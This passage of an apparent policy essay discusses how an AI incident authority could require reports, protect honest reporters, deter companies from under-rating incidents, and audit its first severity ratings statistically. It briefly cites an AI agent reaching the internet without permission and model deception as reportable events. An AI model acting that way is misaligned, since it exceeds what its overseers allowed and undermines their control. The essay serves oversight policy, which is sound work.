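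They also object to laws that require a company to report an incident only after it has established deception or increased catastrophic risk. Often only an investigation can establish these facts, and one purpose of the report is to let the government discover them. Requiring reports for a short list of observable events would avoid this problem. For example, a developer can tell that an agent has reached the internet without permission before knowing why.

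Relying on voluntary reporting alone is risky. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports since 1975, but when the Federal Railroad Administration copied it, only 23 of about 800 railroads took part. Wei and Heim doubt that AI would resemble aviation, partly because AI companies compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical data. It therefore makes sense to require reports of the most serious near misses, as GovAI recommends, and to use voluntary channels for minor ones.

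### Legal risk and deliberate under-rating

A developer may fear that a high provisional rating will become evidence in a lawsuit. Physicians have similar concerns about incident reports. In one survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Companies may also keep fewer records if they expect the records to be used in court. GovAI's proposals on safe harbours and data preservation therefore belong together, since a promise of leniency does little to help investigators if the logs no longer exist.

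A safe harbour should protect a prompt and honest report but not the conduct that caused the harm. In the ambulance case, the authority would not base a fine on what the developer admitted in its first call, but the disabled patient could still sue using hospital records and the developer's logs. Each rating should also state that it isn't a finding of fault. NHS England similarly told hospitals that an apology is not an admission of liability. Courts might still give weight to a rating, so lawmakers would have to decide how lawyers may use it.

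IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* combines safe harbours with legal penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, and suggests approved auditors to help detect it. The penalties matter because a developer can under-rate an incident on purpose. Wei and Heim describe how companies used a loophole in some US states' data breach laws, which did not require notice if the stolen data were encrypted. Companies stayed silent even when the thief had also taken the key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole.

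The authority can reduce what developers gain from under-rating incidents by setting the severity level itself and publishing the developer's estimate next to it. Anyone can then see whether a developer's estimates are nearly always lower than the final ratings. A developer could still influence the rating by choosing which evidence to send. Gomez and colleagues note that developers usually see the first signs of danger and have the least incentive to report them. Victims, cloud providers and companies that build on the model therefore need their own way to report.

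Regulators may also want a low rating if a serious incident would suggest that they had failed. Wei and Heim find that one body rarely succeeds at both learning from incidents and punishing companies for them. In US aviation, NASA runs the voluntary reporting system, while another agency regulates the airlines. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but has no regulatory authority, which makes companies more willing to cooperate. CSET has proposed an independent investigation agency for AI. If such an agency also issued the ratings, a separate regulator could still fine a developer that withheld logs.

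An AI authority shouldn't decide how deeply to investigate an incident from its severity level alone. A near miss with an unfamiliar cause may deserve more study than a harmful incident that investigators already understand. The NHS in England dropped its separate category of serious incidents when it introduced the *Patient Safety Incident Response Framework*. The authority still needs a severity level to decide how urgently to respond.

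Investigators need records of what users typed, what an agent did and which model version was running, but Sidhu and colleagues point out that these logs threaten privacy and that removing names does not always protect users. The authority could require developers to keep detailed logs for a short time and, if an incident occurs, to preserve only the relevant ones.

### Auditing the first ratings

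Once a year, the authority should check whether its first ratings tend to be too low or too high. Suppose that 40 closed incidents started at level 3, and that 22 stayed there, 14 rose and 4 fell.

First ratings appear to be too low on average, since 14 of the 18 changes were increases. If increases and decreases were equally likely, a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur only about 3% of the time. If every change was by one level, the average first rating was a quarter of a level too low.

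Starting every incident now rated 3 at level 4 would make the ratings less accurate, because at most 14 of the 40 would then match their final level, compared with 22 now. The authority can instead publish the past results with each new rating of 3: "Of 40 earlier incidents that started at this level, 14 ended higher and 4 lower." It should also read the files to find out why ratings rose. Suppose victims' records were missing on the first day in 15 of the 40 incidents, and 10 of those 15 rose by one level. The authority could then start at 4 when the records are missing and keep its other starting ratings the same. It should test this rule on the next year's incidents, because a pattern in 40 files can arise by chance.

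There are too few incidents for a precise correction. The 14 rises are 35% of the total, with a 95% confidence interval of about 22% to 50%. The incidents may also not be independent. If six of the rises came from one fault in one model, they count as one, which leaves nine rises against four falls. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 27% of the time by chance. Comparisons between developers are even less reliable. If one company had three changes, all three would be upwards one time in eight by chance.

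The stricter standard for lowering a rating can also distort the audit. Suppose that 5 of the 22 unchanged incidents would have fallen to level 2 under an equal standard. There would then have been 14 rises and 9 falls, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 40% of the time. To avoid this distortion, a panel should rate the closed files again without seeing the earlier levels, choosing the most likely level for each. The panel's ratings also make it pointless for an official to avoid revisions in order to look accurate.

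Auditors should check each level separately, because ratings of 0 and 5 can each move in only one direction. They should also list the incidents that are still open, since severe ones may take longest to close. Finally, they should count how often the published range included the panel's level. If the ranges are meant to be right 90% of the time, about 36 of the 40 should include it. If only 30 do, the authority has been overconfident and should publish wider ranges.
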